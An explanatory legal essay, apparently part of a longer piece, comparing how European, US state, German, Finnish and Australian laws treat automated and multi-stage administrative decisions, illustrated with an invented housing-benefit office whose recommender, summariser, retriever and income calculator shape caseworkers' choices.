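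The judges were concerned that treating the score as only preparation would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would have made no decision, and the lender could claim that its own decision wasn't solely automated. The applicant also couldn't get an explanation from the lender, which usually doesn't know how SCHUFA produced the score.

By the same reasoning, the housing office's recommender may make the legally relevant decision before the caseworker approves anything. The 1% overturn rate can mislead here because it combines grants and refusals, while the German court's finding concerned low scores. If the recommender proposes 2,000 refusals and all 100 overturned proposals are among them, the office follows 95% of the proposed refusals and every proposed grant. Decisions the caseworker makes without seeing the proposal would show better than either percentage whether the caseworker draws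 strongly on it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the process had used their data, and that handing over a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might help. This comparison resembles a replay, but it changes the facts about the person instead of a component's output. An applicant might learn that £100 less income would have led to a grant, but not that another acceptable summary would have too.

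In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to Article 22, including one clarifying when an automated decision is necessary for a contract. The proposal didn't redefine "decision", so it wouldn't change the central point of SCHUFA.

### Decisions made in several stages

Two years before SCHUFA, Binns and Veale (2021) examined the difficulty in *Is That Your Final Decision?*. They identified five complications in applying Article 22 to processes with several stages, and the housing office can illustrate each:

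| Complication | Example in the housing office |
|---|---|
| Automation may be selective | A system refuses some applicants automatically and sends the rest to caseworkers |
| It may be unclear where the decision is | The recommender proposes a refusal and the caseworker approves it |
| Effects may be potential or actual | A low score could lead to refusal but doesn't for this applicant |
| An early stage may foreclose later results | The detector deletes a payslip before anyone sees it |
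| Attention to the last step may hide earlier ones | An auditor interviews the caseworker and ignores the summariser |

The SCHUFA ruling deals with the second and fourth complications when one score dominates the result, but it is less helpful when influence is spread across components. The caseworker may not draw strongly on any one of the summary, the provisions or the income figure, even though the three together leave only one plausible answer. Joint replay could detect this, but the judgment concerned a single score and provides no method for combining several outputs.

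The first complication also bears on SIFMA's request. Sending a doubtful file to a person may well be harmless for that applicant, but if the system refuses everyone else, its sorting decides whose files a person reviews. The operator can't judge the effect of that sorting from the reviewed files alone.

### California's higher threshold

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, they cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output for a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

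1. know how to interpret and use the output
2. review and analyse it along with any other relevant information
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis

Authority alone is therefore not enough, and a caseworker who never looks beyond the summary would probably fail the second requirement. But the rules apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and they do not cover decisions about public benefits.

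CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, told Colorado's officials that their threshold was significantly lower than California's and urged them to raise it. Standard 2 partly does this, because its factors include the reviewer's knowledge, authority and use of other information, which closely match California's three requirements. Colorado's definition of material influence would still cover a tool that assists a person, but an operator could use evidence of the person's role to show that the tool's influence was too small to count.

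Both states' tests leave a problem when the components themselves select the evidence. In the invented pipeline, the five provisions and the summary look like "other information" beside the recommendation, but they come from the same automated system. A reviewer could analyse them carefully and still miss the letter, so reviewing other information protects the applicant only if that information is independent of the components being assessed.

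### Rules about discretion in Germany and Finland

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated administrative decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). Discretion normally means that the authority can choose what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of assessment means that the courts give the authority some freedom in judging whether those conditions are met.

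Many vague legal words involve neither. German courts often review an authority's reading of such a word in full and treat one answer as legally correct. An official may need considerable judgement to find that answer, which is discretion in Dworkin's weak sense. Section 35a still wouldn't necessarily prevent automation, because the legal question is how much freedom the authority has, regardless of how much latitude a component has.

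The rule also covers only full automation. Section 35a would apply if a municipal agent issued a refusal by itself, but not if the agent searched the records, chose the evidence and drafted the refusal, and an official then made the decision. An official who merely signs the draft raises the same doubt as the caseworker in the invented office. Municipalities often act under their own state's procedure law, and many of those laws contain a similar rule.

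German housing benefit falls under a different provision, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code. It permits full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider significant facts that the person supplies and the automated process would miss. This helps prevent omissions, but a person or system still has to recognise which cases need an official. If a model does this screening, that is also a choice the office should test.

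Under Finland's 2023 amendments to its Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official or another person handling the matter has already assessed the parts that do. The automated part must follow processing rules that people have written in advance.

In a Finnish version of the housing office, an official could decide whether an applicant's shorter hours are permanent, and software could then calculate the benefit and issue the decision. The official would make that judgement before there was a result, and so would have no proposal to defer to, but would still depend on the evidence the summariser passed on. A language model that weighs the evidence and recommends an outcome would be hard to fit within the written rules.

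### Australia's drafting guidance

On 5 March 2026, Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts government bills, updated its *Instructor Guidance Note* for agencies preparing legislation. The note, which isn't a statement of official policy, treats automated decision-making as the automation of part or all of an administrative decision process. This includes generating a summary or providing commentary on the law. Colorado's law may exclude the same summary.

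The guidance separates decisions based on objective criteria from those involving judgement. Its examples of judgement include deciding whether someone is fit and proper, has "appropriate qualifications" or has made "reasonable efforts". This idea of judgement is broader than the German test because it includes evaluating facts against a vague standard, even where a court might insist on one correct answer.

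Agencies aren't banned from automating discretionary decisions, but they should seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before asking for legislation that would allow it. Parliamentary committees will examine whether the system might apply fixed criteria where officials ought to consider each case on its merits. Any system that makes a decision under legislation needs express legal authority, even if the criteria are objective. That requirement might have exposed the problem with Robodebt's averaging sooner, because drafters would have had to state what the system could decide and on what basis.

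The guidance also requires the law to name someone, by position or title, who is ultimately responsible. It calls for a natural person but then allows an organisation with its own legal personality. Usually the legislation deems whoever is named to have made the system's decision. This gives an applicant someone to hold accountable, but a legislature can deem one person responsible for a million decisions, so it isn't evidence that the minister or department head considered the application.

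### One component under each kind of law

The income calculator and the rule retriever show what the two kinds of law cover. Suppose that the calculator handles only steady monthly pay and applies the fixed £1,200 threshold. It has no latitude, but its result often settles the case. The retriever can return different sets of five "relevant" provisions, but none of 300 replays with other permissible sets changed an outcome. Suppose also that each law applies to the office and that the benefit rules give its officials no legal discretion.

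| Law | Calculator: influence without choice | Retriever: choice without measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Probably covered, unless the final rules exempt fixed cut-offs | Probably not covered without evidence that it affects outcomes |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Possibly a decision if the office draws strongly on the result | Probably not a decision by itself |
| California | Covered if nobody is properly involved | Unlikely to be covered by itself |
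| German section 35a | Full automation possible if a law permits it | Its choice of provisions doesn't by itself prevent full automation |
| Finland | Suitable for automation under written rules | Hard to automate fully unless written rules fix the selection |
| Australian guidance | Needs express authority if it makes the decision | Counts as automated support for a decision |

Laws about influence can give people an explanation or a review when a fixed rule harms them. An applicant can then challenge a wrong income figure, and a group of applicants may discover that the rule itself is faulty, as Danielle Johnson did with universal credit. Laws about discretion can miss that harm because they treat a fixed result as a reason to allow automation.

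A legislature can apply laws about discretion before the first case arrives. It can see that "reasonable efforts" calls for judgement without running 300 replays. These laws work less well for the retriever, because its choice comes from its instruction and may never appear in the statute. An authority could correctly report that the law leaves no discretion while the model chooses which parts of that law anyone sees.

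The 300 unchanged replays also can't rule out an effect on as many as 100 applicants a year, and they go out of date. If the office adds a provision on shared houses next month, the old replays won't show whether the retriever finds it.
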